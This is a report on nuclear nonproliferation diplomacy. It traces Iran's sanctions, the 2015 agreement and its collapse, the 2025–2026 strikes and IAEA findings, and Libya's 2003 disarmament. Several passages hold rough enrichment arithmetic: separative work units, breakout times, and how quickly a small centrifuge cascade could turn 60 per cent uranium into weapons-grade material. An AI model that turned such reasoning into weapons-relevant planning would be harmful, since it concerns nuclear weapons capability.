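The insurance ban affected countries that had not joined the embargo, because European insurers covered most of the world's tankers. The U.S. Energy Information Administration judged the ban particularly effective and noted that some Asian buyers had to stop importing temporarily. The American exemption gave buyers a reason to keep cutting their imports. Even China, which rejected the sanctions, bought about a fifth less Iranian oil in 2012.

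### Economic damage and more centrifuges

By the end of 2006, Iran had installed 328 centrifuges in its pilot plant at Natanz, in two cascades of 164. By late 2011 it had about 8,000 at Natanz and Fordow. It then more than doubled that number in the two years when the sanctions did the most damage. The export figures below come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration, and the other figures are approximate.

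| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed, November | 8,000 | 13,000 | 19,000 |
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | 2.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 million (January to September) |
| Rials to the dollar on the open market, November | 13,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Oil export revenue fell from $95 billion in 2011 to $69 billion in 2012, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA* (2013). Katzman (2015), in *Iran Sanctions*, estimates that the economy shrank by about 10 per cent over two years. Inflation passed 50 per cent.

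The sanctions did not stop Iran from building centrifuges, but Iran had made less progress than the number of machines suggests. Only about half of the 19,000 were enriching uranium. Most were a 1970s design that broke down often, and import bans on special steel and carbon fibre probably delayed better models. Around 2010, Iran also lost about 1,000 machines at Natanz to Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Still, Iran was producing more enriched uranium than ever, and the idle machines gave it something to bargain with.

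### Secret talks and a new president

The P5+1 met Iran three times between April and June 2012, without result. In July, American officials met Iranians secretly in Oman, whose ruler, Sultan Qaboos, had offered to mediate. At a second meeting there in March 2013, William Burns, the US deputy secretary of state, told the Iranians that the United States would consider limited enrichment in Iran as part of a final agreement, subject to strict inspection. Washington had previously insisted that Iran stop enriching, although the 2006 offer had left open whether it might one day resume.

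Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still Iran's president, but the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final say and had permitted the secret talks. In June 2013 Hassan Rouhani, who had been Iran's nuclear negotiator from 2003 to 2005, won the presidential election after promising to end the country's isolation. The talks sped up once he took office in August. In September he and Obama spoke by telephone, the first direct conversation between the two countries' presidents since 1979.

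On 24 November 2013 Iran and the P5+1 agreed an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action. Iran would stop enriching above 5 per cent and dilute or convert all its 20 per cent uranium. It would install no more centrifuges, do no major work on the Arak reactor and give inspectors daily access to Natanz and Fordow. In return it received relief worth about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place. Under the deal, a final agreement would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme", so Iran had its central demand in writing before it gave up most of its capacity.

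The interim deal took effect in January 2014, and the two sides extended it while they negotiated.

### What the 2015 agreement limited

On 14 July 2015 they concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Its main effect was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

| | Before | Under the JCPOA | Duration of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
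| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | Nearly 20 per cent (until the interim deal) | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium, as gas | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow | About 2,700 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges, no uranium | 15 years |
| Breakout time | Two to three months | At least a year | About 10 years |

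A rough calculation shows why the limits had to work together. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. One of Iran's older centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do around 4,500. Starting with the 300 kilograms of low-enriched gas that Iran could keep would save about 900 units. The time needed is therefore

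(5,400 − 900) ÷ 4,500 = 1 year.

Cutting the number of centrifuges alone would have achieved much less than also reducing the uranium stockpile. If Iran had kept its 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, it would already have done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, and 5,060 centrifuges could have done the rest in only two or three months.

Breakout time covers only uranium production at known plants. It leaves out the time needed to build a weapon, and a secret plant would make it meaningless. Iran therefore agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and to let inspectors monitor its uranium mines and its production of centrifuge parts. If Iran refused access to a suspect site, a commission of the parties could require it to open the site within 24 days. Iran also removed the core of the Arak reactor, filled it with concrete and began redesigning the reactor to produce little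 plutonium.

UN sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, only after the IAEA had verified the main steps. The EU lifted its oil embargo, and the United States waived its penalties on foreign companies and banks, though most American companies still could not trade with Iran. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran had not complied with "most of the resolutions' provisions". The Council withdrew its demand for suspension in exchange for limits that Iran was willing to observe.

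### How snapback worked

The JCPOA's Western parties worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, dealt with this through a procedure known as snapback. The resolution's full text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It worked as follows:

1. Any country in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another party.
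2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council adopted the resolution, the sanctions stayed lifted.
4. If it did not, all the provisions of the six resolutions from 1696 to 1929 applied again at midnight after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decided otherwise.
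5. The country that had complained could stop the process within the 30 days by reporting that the parties had resolved the problem.

Under snapback, continuing sanctions relief required nine Council votes and no veto, the same requirement that usually applies to new sanctions. Russia could vote to keep the sanctions lifted, but it could not force the United States, Britain or France to agree, and a Russian veto would only have brought the sanctions back. The complaining country did not need a veto if fewer than nine members supported relief. When the E3 used the procedure in 2025, the sanctions returned for lack of votes to continue relief (UN News, 2025).

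Snapback removed the main weakness in Goldschmidt's proposal for staged penalties, that a permanent member could veto each stage. Russia and China accepted snapback for one country, as part of a deal they wanted, and with an expiry date of 18 October 2025. But it brought back every sanction at once, so it was badly suited to small violations. Iran also warned, in a statement recorded in Resolution 2231, that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop observing the agreement. The Council could restore the sanctions in law but could not make Russia or China enforce them.

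### Closing the file on past weapons work

Iran wanted the IAEA to end its investigation into nuclear weapons research before sanctions relief began. In 2007 Iran and the agency had agreed on a plan that settled most of the questions inspectors had at the time. But Iran disputed the authenticity of documents about warhead design and refused to discuss them in detail, partly because it said the answers would expose its conventional missiles. The two sides met ten times between January 2012 and May 2013 without agreeing on how to proceed.

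On the day the parties concluded the JCPOA, the IAEA and Iran signed a "road-map" with a timetable for finishing the inquiry. In its final assessment, on 2 December 2015, the agency confirmed the coordinated weapons effort that ended in 2003 and rejected some of Iran's civilian explanations. It also reported that inspectors could not verify what had happened at Parchin, a military base where they suspected Iran had tested explosives. On 15 December the Board closed its consideration of the matter.

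Findlay calls the assessment extraordinary because the IAEA mainly reported that both sides had completed the steps on time. It gave no sign that inspectors would keep pursuing the unanswered questions. North Korea's 1994 deal had postponed a similar inquiry for years, whereas the Board ended this one within five months. The investigation had been blocked for most of a decade, and insisting on a confession might have deprived inspectors of the access that the JCPOA gave them. But ending the investigation did not account for the material. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance again in 2025, it relied partly on undeclared sites from that earlier programme.

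The agreement kept one incentive for Iran to be more open. The remaining UN restrictions could be lifted early if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Findlay notes that even Australia and Canada, which cooperated fully, had waited years for that conclusion.

### Did sanctions or concessions produce the deal?

The January 2015 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* said that sanctions had "arguably contributed" to Iran's acceptance of the interim deal. By November, after the final deal, the report said "undoubtedly contributed". The timing supports that judgement. After losing more than half of its oil exports, Iran elected a president who had promised to improve relations with the countries that had imposed the sanctions, and it made its first large concessions since 2004. It also gave up its uranium enriched to 20 per cent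 in 2013 for a small part of the relief it wanted, which suggests that it expected the rest to be worth having.

The case for concessions starts with Iran's offer before the sanctions. In March 2005 Iran proposed to the E3 starting with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection. The E3 refused because they wanted no enrichment at all. In 2012, with the oil embargo about to take effect, Iran still would not accept the P5+1's terms. It agreed to a deal only after the United States indicated that enrichment could continue. The JCPOA then allowed 5,060 working centrifuges, more than Iran had proposed to start with in 2005.

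The two explanations fit together if Iran was weighing the value of sanctions relief against what it would have to give up. The measures of 2010 to 2012 made relief more valuable, and American acceptance of enrichment reduced what Iran would have to give up. The failed talks of 2012 suggest that sanctions alone would not have been enough, though Iran had felt their full force only briefly by then. It is harder to judge whether the concession alone would have been enough. Iran had itself proposed a limit on centrifuges, so it might well have accepted some limit without an oil embargo. Without the embargo, it would have been much less likely to ship out nearly all its enriched uranium, rebuild the Arak reactor and accept such close monitoring.

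Iran also put pressure on the United States by expanding its enrichment program. In 2006 the United States was asking Iran to give up a few hundred centrifuges. By 2013 Iran had 19,000 and could have produced enough uranium for a bomb in two or three months, and American officials no longer thought they could negotiate the number of centrifuges down to zero.

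## The collapse of the agreement and the resort to force: Iran, 2018 to 2026

The United States left the 2015 agreement (JCPOA) in May 2018, while Iran was still keeping to it. Iran started breaking the agreement's limits a year later, and by June 2025 it had enough near-weapons-grade uranium for about ten bombs. That month the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States soon joined, and both attacked again in February 2026. The bombing wrecked Iran's main enrichment plants, but inspectors have not seen the enriched uranium since.

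### The United States leaves the agreement

From January 2016 the IAEA checked Iran's plants and uranium stocks against the JCPOA's limits and reported every quarter. Iran twice slightly exceeded the heavy water limit. Otherwise the inspectors found Iran within the limits, with far less than the 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium it was allowed.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported abroad. He also cited documents that Israel had recently taken from Tehran, which showed that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. By November the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted, including penalties on foreign companies that bought Iranian oil. The other parties stayed in the agreement, but most large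 European companies left Iran rather than risk their American business.

The US withdrawal in 2018 was not a response to non-compliance, since no inspector had reported a breach. Iran now faced heavy sanctions whether or not it complied, as Iraq had in the late 1990s.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year while it pressed the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. It then broke the limits in stages and said it would return to them once it received the promised relief.

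| When | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and enriched above 3.67 per cent |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 per cent |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol, giving early notice of new plants and letting inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent |

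Most of these steps broke only the JCPOA, because the safeguards agreement does not limit enrichment. The exception was Iran's refusal to give early notice of new plants. The IAEA regards such notice as a legal duty that Iran cannot end on its own. According to Crisis Group, Iran also changed the set-up at Fordow for making highly enriched uranium without telling the IAEA, which called this inconsistent with the safeguards agreement.

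The early steps were easy to reverse, but the later ones gave Iran experience that could not be undone. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) describes Iran experimenting with shortcuts between enrichment levels. By then Iran had 113.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent and about 18 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent.

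In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to its 60 per cent stock, which had reached 182 kilograms. The Institute for Science and International Security thought the offer too easy to reverse to justify holding back a critical resolution. The Board adopted one, and Iran sped up. Between February and May 2025 its 60 per cent stock grew from 275 to 409 kilograms, which is almost one significant quantity a month. By 13 June it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, this was enough for

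440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10 bombs.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

The second finding of non-compliance came from a separate inquiry into places where Iran had declared no nuclear material. It did not concern this stockpile, which Iran had declared.

In 2019 inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran that Israel had publicly identified, and found particles of processed uranium. They asked about three more sites. Iran refused access to two of them for months, then agreed in August 2020 to let inspectors take samples. During later, unsuccessful talks on reviving the JCPOA, Iran demanded that the IAEA end the inquiry. According to DW, the agency answered that it had to account for all nuclear material.

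*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board's resolution of 12 June, relied on conclusions the IAEA had set out in May. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had belonged to an "undeclared, structured programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. From 2009 to 2018, Iran had stored leftover nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad. It then moved these items, and inspectors do not know where they went. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in the 1990s was also missing.

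The undeclared work was more than twenty years old, but Iran had recently obstructed the inspectors by cleaning up sites and giving explanations they did not find credible. The Board therefore based its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019.

The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed and 11 abstentions. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, but it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The sponsors, the United States and the E3, said in a statement issued by the UK government (2025) that Iran still had a chance to comply before the Board made that report.

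This finding dates from June 2025, not June 2026 as some accounts state. The sponsors' June 2026 statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), places it "one year ago".

### The attack of June 2025

Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant and better centrifuges for Fordow. It told the IAEA that the plant was at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iran.

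There is no good evidence that the finding caused the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on 13 June that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to strike at the end of April. If that is true, Israel had chosen force well before the vote. The Board had expressly supported a diplomatic solution, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack began. The finding may have influenced the timing or made the attack easier to justify, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of supplying a pretext. But *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) gives only the sequence of events, which is not enough to show whether the finding led to the attack. The finding did not give anyone legal authority to attack, which only the Security Council could have done. Israel and the United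 States said they were acting in self-defence.

Israel's bombing lasted until 24 June. On 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, using its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the underground plants. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks affected seven facilities that had held declared nuclear material, as well as the unfinished reactor at Arak.

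The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors still returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor and the Tehran research reactor. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections everywhere. Iran promised to report on the bombed sites and the material in them, but never did.

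### The return of UN sanctions

Snapback, the procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions, was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The United States had tried to use it in August 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members held that it had given up the right by leaving the JCPOA. That left the decision to the E3, who offered in the summer of 2025 to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not meet these conditions, and on 28 August the E3 triggered snapback by notifying the Council.

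On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed by four votes to nine. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Russia and China deny that UN sanctions on Iran returned. They argue that the E3 had no right to use snapback, partly because the Europeans had failed to deliver the economic benefits they promised. In the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*, Britain replied that the E3 had followed the procedure in full and that more than 60 IAEA reports had documented Iran's escalation. Britain has the stronger case on the text of Resolution 2231, under which the sanctions returned automatically. That legal advantage has little practical effect, because China buys most of Iran's oil.

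The threat of snapback may have had some effect, since Iran signed the Cairo agreement twelve days into the 30-day countdown. Carrying it out achieved less, because American sanctions on Iranian oil had been back since 2018 and the UN measures added little economic pressure. Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void, though it probably would not have honoured it anyway. Davenport (2025) notes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that by November Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement.

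### A second war and a disputed clause

On 20 November 2025 the Board demanded precise information on the uranium stock, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. In January the IAEA warned that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. Iran replied on 2 February 2026 that the attacks, and the threat of more, had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

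The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi attended to advise on verification. On 27 February the IAEA sent its members a critical report, and the next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026), a Reuters story published before the bombing started, noted that Washington could use the report to support its case against Iran. But Trump had already massed forces in the region and threatened to use them, so the report is unlikely to have been decisive.

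The new attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, and Iran reported several strikes on the Bushehr site. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor. A strike in late March severely damaged the heavy water plant near Arak.

By June the negotiators had narrowed the nuclear dispute to limits on enrichment, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites, and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). The two governments signed an interim deal, the Islamabad memorandum, around 17 June, and disagreed almost at once about its terms on inspections. Iran denied that it had agreed to let inspectors into the bombed enrichment sites. Grossi cited the signed text and insisted that the inspections were "going to happen", as Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's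 nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported.

The inspections did not happen. Iran says the United States broke the memorandum after three weeks by resuming its attacks, then imposed more sanctions and a naval blockade. The fighting makes it impossible to know whether Iran would eventually have opened the sites.

### The report to the Security Council

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board decided |
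|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance and deferred the report |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information on the uranium stock |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Recalled the finding and demanded access "without delay" |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The Board's membership changes each autumn after the September meeting, so the Board had the same members for the last three votes. Some of them evidently lost patience with Iran during the year, even though Iran was under attack for much of that time.

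The sponsors called the report a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute in a joint statement published by the UK government. They listed the earlier meetings at which the Board had postponed the report to give Iran more time, and argued that Iran's cooperation had worsened instead. Their position does not fully match either of the two readings of the Statute that lawyers have disputed since 2003. They treated the duty to report as binding but the timing as a matter for diplomacy, which allowed them to use the report as a threat for fifteen months.

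Reporting Iran to the Security Council was a weak threat by 2026. A report in 2006 had opened the way to the first UN sanctions on Iran, but those sanctions were now already back in force, and Russia and China would veto new ones. The Council met on 27 October. Grossi urged Iran to give inspectors information and access "without any further delay", and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the Board's report as largely symbolic. The Board had closed Syria's case the same day it reported Iran, and the sponsors cited this as proof that a state could choose another path.

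### Can a bombed state keep inspectors out?

*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) is Iran's fullest defence. In it, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, made four main objections on 9 September.

His first point was that Iran could not give safe access to bombed sites during a war, and that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, replied for the sponsors that no current technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out and that they were ready to return at short notice. This reply addressed the risks from radiation and rubble but not the risk of new air strikes, which one of the sponsors was carrying out. That week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers.

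Najafi also relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which let a state suspend a treaty duty if unforeseen events have made it impossible to perform or have radically changed the circumstances. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend safeguards "under any circumstances". Even if the Convention applies, it would excuse Iran only from what it cannot do. The 2025 bombing left 13 declared facilities unaffected, yet Iran admitted inspectors to none of them between the June and September Board meetings. Iran can also report what it stored in a bombed tunnel without admitting anyone to it.

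Najafi's argument about evidence is weaker. He said the Board could not find non-compliance because the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. Iran's safeguards agreement, like others of its kind, does not require proof of diversion for such a finding.

Finally, he objected that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past work in December 2015. But inspectors found the uranium particles after that date, and the non-compliance finding concerned Iran's refusal to explain them. The attacks cannot excuse that refusal either, because it began six years earlier.

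The legal debate leaves out a further reason for Iran's secrecy, which is that telling inspectors where the surviving uranium is may also reveal its location to the air forces that bombed Iran. Iran hinted at this in February 2026, when it told the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Najafi also complained that the sponsors had not condemned the attacks, although IAEA members had resolved in past decades that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. These objections do not release Iran from its obligations, but they help explain why Russia and China could present the Board's votes as one-sided.

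### The debate on leaving the treaty

President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that Iran would not leave the NPT over the return of UN sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Support for withdrawal grew in parliament after the second war. On 20 September 2026, eleven days after the Board's report, lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Its sponsor argued that, after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm.

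Another member of parliament, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that higher officials had directed that Iran stay in the treaty. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports his own view that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that merely debating the bill could be damaging.

The deputy speaker said in late September that parliament would consider the proposal. According to Euronews, by mid-November members were also discussing whether to change Iran's stated policy of not building nuclear weapons. On 15 November Press TV quoted a senior member who called withdrawal a "serious national demand", which suggests that the bill had not yet passed.

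Iran would gain little by leaving the treaty now. It already keeps inspectors away from almost everything, and giving three months' notice of withdrawal would allow its enemies that long to attack. Leaving might also embarrass Russia and China, which have defended Iran as a treaty member with legal rights. The threat to leave is probably more useful to Iran than leaving, at least until it has the weapon that Ardestani mentioned.

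### What force destroyed and what it hid

| | Effect of the attacks | What inspectors cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Destroyed or badly damaged all three known working plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow | Where the fourth plant, at Isfahan, is and whether it holds uranium |
| Enriched uranium | Probably buried some of it | How much survives, where it is and in what form |
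| Centrifuges | Probably destroyed most of those installed | How many Iran has in storage or is making |
| Arak | Damaged the unfinished reactor and the heavy water plant | Whether Iran has resumed work there |

Before the attacks, Iran was producing almost a bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month. Sanctions, negotiation and Board resolutions had failed to stop this production, but the bombing very probably did. Iranian officials say the country no longer enriches uranium. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years.

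But most of the uranium probably survived. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent material remains at one site, and that alone would be nearly enough for five bombs. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

Iran could enrich this material for a bomb without rebuilding Natanz, though it would still have to make the bomb itself. By a rough calculation, enriching enough for one bomb from 60 to 90 per cent takes about 60 separative work units, around 1 per cent of the work required from natural uranium. A single cascade of 164 older centrifuges, the size Iran was running in 2006, could do that in about five months, and newer models could do it much faster. Such a cascade would fit in a small building, so the Isfahan plant matters more than its size might suggest. In November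 2026 the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Some of this uncertainty predates the bombing. Inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in February 2021, when Iran stopped letting them into its workshops. Until June 2025, though, they still visited the enrichment plants regularly, and they had measured all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms. If Iran had started enriching that material further at a declared plant, they would probably have noticed within days or weeks, whereas now they could miss it entirely. The only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting were at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

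In Iraq, inspectors removed what the bombing had missed, because the defeated government had accepted binding ceasefire terms. Iran has accepted no such terms. On 21 November, Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, thought a deal on its enriched uranium was feasible as long as the material stayed in the country. The same day, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks between Iran and the United States had stalled over the stockpile.

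Even with a deal, inspectors might never be able to account for all of Iran's enriched uranium. If Iran handed over 350 kilograms and said the bombing had destroyed the rest, inspectors would have to search collapsed tunnels for traces of the missing 90 kilograms, enough for two bombs. Iraq faced years of suspicion because it could not prove what it had destroyed in secret, and Iran could face the same problem over uranium that other countries bombed.

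## Disclosure in exchange for normal relations: Libya

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up a secret nuclear weapons programme, whose existence its foreign minister had dismissed in January as CIA propaganda. American and British teams shipped out most of the equipment within three months. The IAEA's Board then found Libya in non-compliance and praised it in the same paragraph of its resolution, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions. In 2011 Western air strikes helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, the leader who had made the deal. North Korean and Iranian officials have since cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

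### What Libya had bought

Gaddafi began seeking a bomb in 1970, the year after he took power. He first tried to buy one ready-made, but China, Pakistan and India all refused. His main supplier later was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had helped build his own country's bomb and sold the technology abroad through a network of middlemen and workshops. The IAEA set out the purchases in a report of September 2008:

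- In January 1984 Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology, and Libya decided that it lacked the skills and resources to use it.
- In 1991 Libya received some drawings and parts. Much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in a store in Dubai after the UN imposed sanctions the next year.
- In 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges, an early Pakistani design, and parts for 200 more.
- In 2000 and 2001 it imported about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas. It also received two centrifuges of a better design, the L-2, and eventually ordered 10,000 of them.
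- In late 2001 or early 2002 it received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

Libya never enriched any uranium and was far from having a plant with 10,000 working L-2 centrifuges, which could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs a year. The L-2 parts arrived without rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that are hardest to make. Libyan technicians first got a single L-1 working in October 2000. By April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons, they had started three small cascades but completed none.

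Libya could not make its own uranium hexafluoride. It bought a conversion plant from a Japanese company in 1986, but the plant was not designed to produce the gas and never operated. If the 2 tonnes of hexafluoride Libya imported contained natural uranium, they held about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of what one bomb needs. Inspectors found no sign that Libya had begun work on a weapon, and judged that it could not have made the parts for one.

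### Separate sanctions for separate demands

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents, and in 1992 the Security Council imposed sanctions to make Libya hand them over. The United States already had its own sanctions on Libya, and for years it wanted Gaddafi out of power. *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly's study of the Libyan case, argues that this aim made a deal impossible, since no leader will trade away his weapons to a government that means to overthrow him anyway.

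In August 1998 the two governments separated their demands. The Council would suspend UN sanctions once Libya surrendered the suspects for trial in the Netherlands, while the American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Gaddafi handed over the suspects in April 1999, after receiving assurances that the trial would not be used to undermine his government. The Council suspended its sanctions at once.

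Secret talks with the United States and Britain began the next month. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* recounts that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Americans set the offer aside because their intelligence showed no urgent threat and the families of the Lockerbie victims wanted that case settled first. Libya agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion in August 2003. The Council formally lifted its sanctions in September, but the United States abstained and kept its own, citing Libya's weapons programmes and its past support for terrorism, the Arms Control Association reported.

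### The secret talks of 2003

By then the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, were running a second set of talks. Most of the dates below come from *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017), which draws on interviews with the officials involved.

| 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the Libyan intelligence chief tell MI6 they want to "clear the air" about weapons |
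| 20 March | The invasion of Iraq begins |
| April to August | Three meetings in Europe; Libya will not accept verification |
| Early September | Gaddafi receives the CIA and MI6 negotiators in Tripoli and denies having banned weapons |
| 3 October | Italian authorities remove thousands of centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya |
| 7 October | Britain tells Libya about the seizure |
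| 19 to 29 October | American and British experts visit Libya, which conceals much of its nuclear work |
| 20 November | The CIA confronts Libya with a recording of Khan and the head of the Libyan programme discussing centrifuges |
| 1 to 12 December | On a second visit, Libya admits the weapons programme and reveals the bomb design |
| 13 December | American soldiers capture Saddam Hussein |
| 18 December | Tony Blair telephones Gaddafi to settle the public statement |
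| 19 December | Libya makes the announcement |

The CIA and MI6 kept the seizure of the cargo secret. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who knew nothing of the talks, had planned a press conference about it, but the head of the CIA stopped him. Gaddafi feared that any admission would become a pretext for an attack, as he thought had happened to Iraq. His son Saif al-Islam later said the secrecy about the ship persuaded Gaddafi that the US and Britain did not plan to use an admission that way.

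Libya confessed only after two governments had shown it how much they already knew. UNIDIR counts it among the states that reported themselves, which is formally correct because Libya briefed the IAEA's Director General on 20 December. The IAEA had been inspecting Libya's declared facilities since the 1980s without discovering the centrifuge programme.

### Removing the equipment

On the night of 25 January 2004, a US Air Force transport plane with its markings painted over landed near Tripoli. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) describes how the crew loaded about 25 tonnes of cargo, including the hexafluoride, centrifuge components and missile guidance sets, in under five hours. A ship took away another 1,000 tons in March, including the conversion plant and 38 tons of special steel for centrifuges.

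Donald Mahley, who led the American team, compared its experience in Libya with that of UN inspectors in Iraq. Libyan officials had clear orders to cooperate and nearly always took his team wherever it asked to go. Libya was less honest about its chemical weapons. After Gaddafi fell, the new government found several hundred undeclared shells and other munitions filled with mustard agent.

### A finding with praise attached

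The Board met on 10 March 2004 and found in a resolution that Libya's past failures "constituted non-compliance". The resolution asked the Director General to report this "for information purposes only", and commended Libya for the steps it had taken and agreed to take to correct the failures. Annan (2004) passed the resolution to the Security Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*.

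The Board had reported Romania in the same way twelve years earlier, but that case involved a tiny amount of plutonium and a dictator who had since fallen. Libya had been trying to build a bomb, and the government responsible was still in power. The Board evidently cared less about the seriousness of the breach than about whether the Security Council still needed to act. Reporting the finding without requesting action met the Statute's requirement and did not punish Libya for confessing.

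Verification took another four and a half years. Libya began applying the Additional Protocol at the end of December 2003 and often gave inspectors more access than the Protocol required. Some of its equipment carried traces of highly enriched uranium, which Libya said had come with the imported machines. Pakistan sent the IAEA centrifuge parts for comparison in 2005, and the samples supported Libya's explanation.

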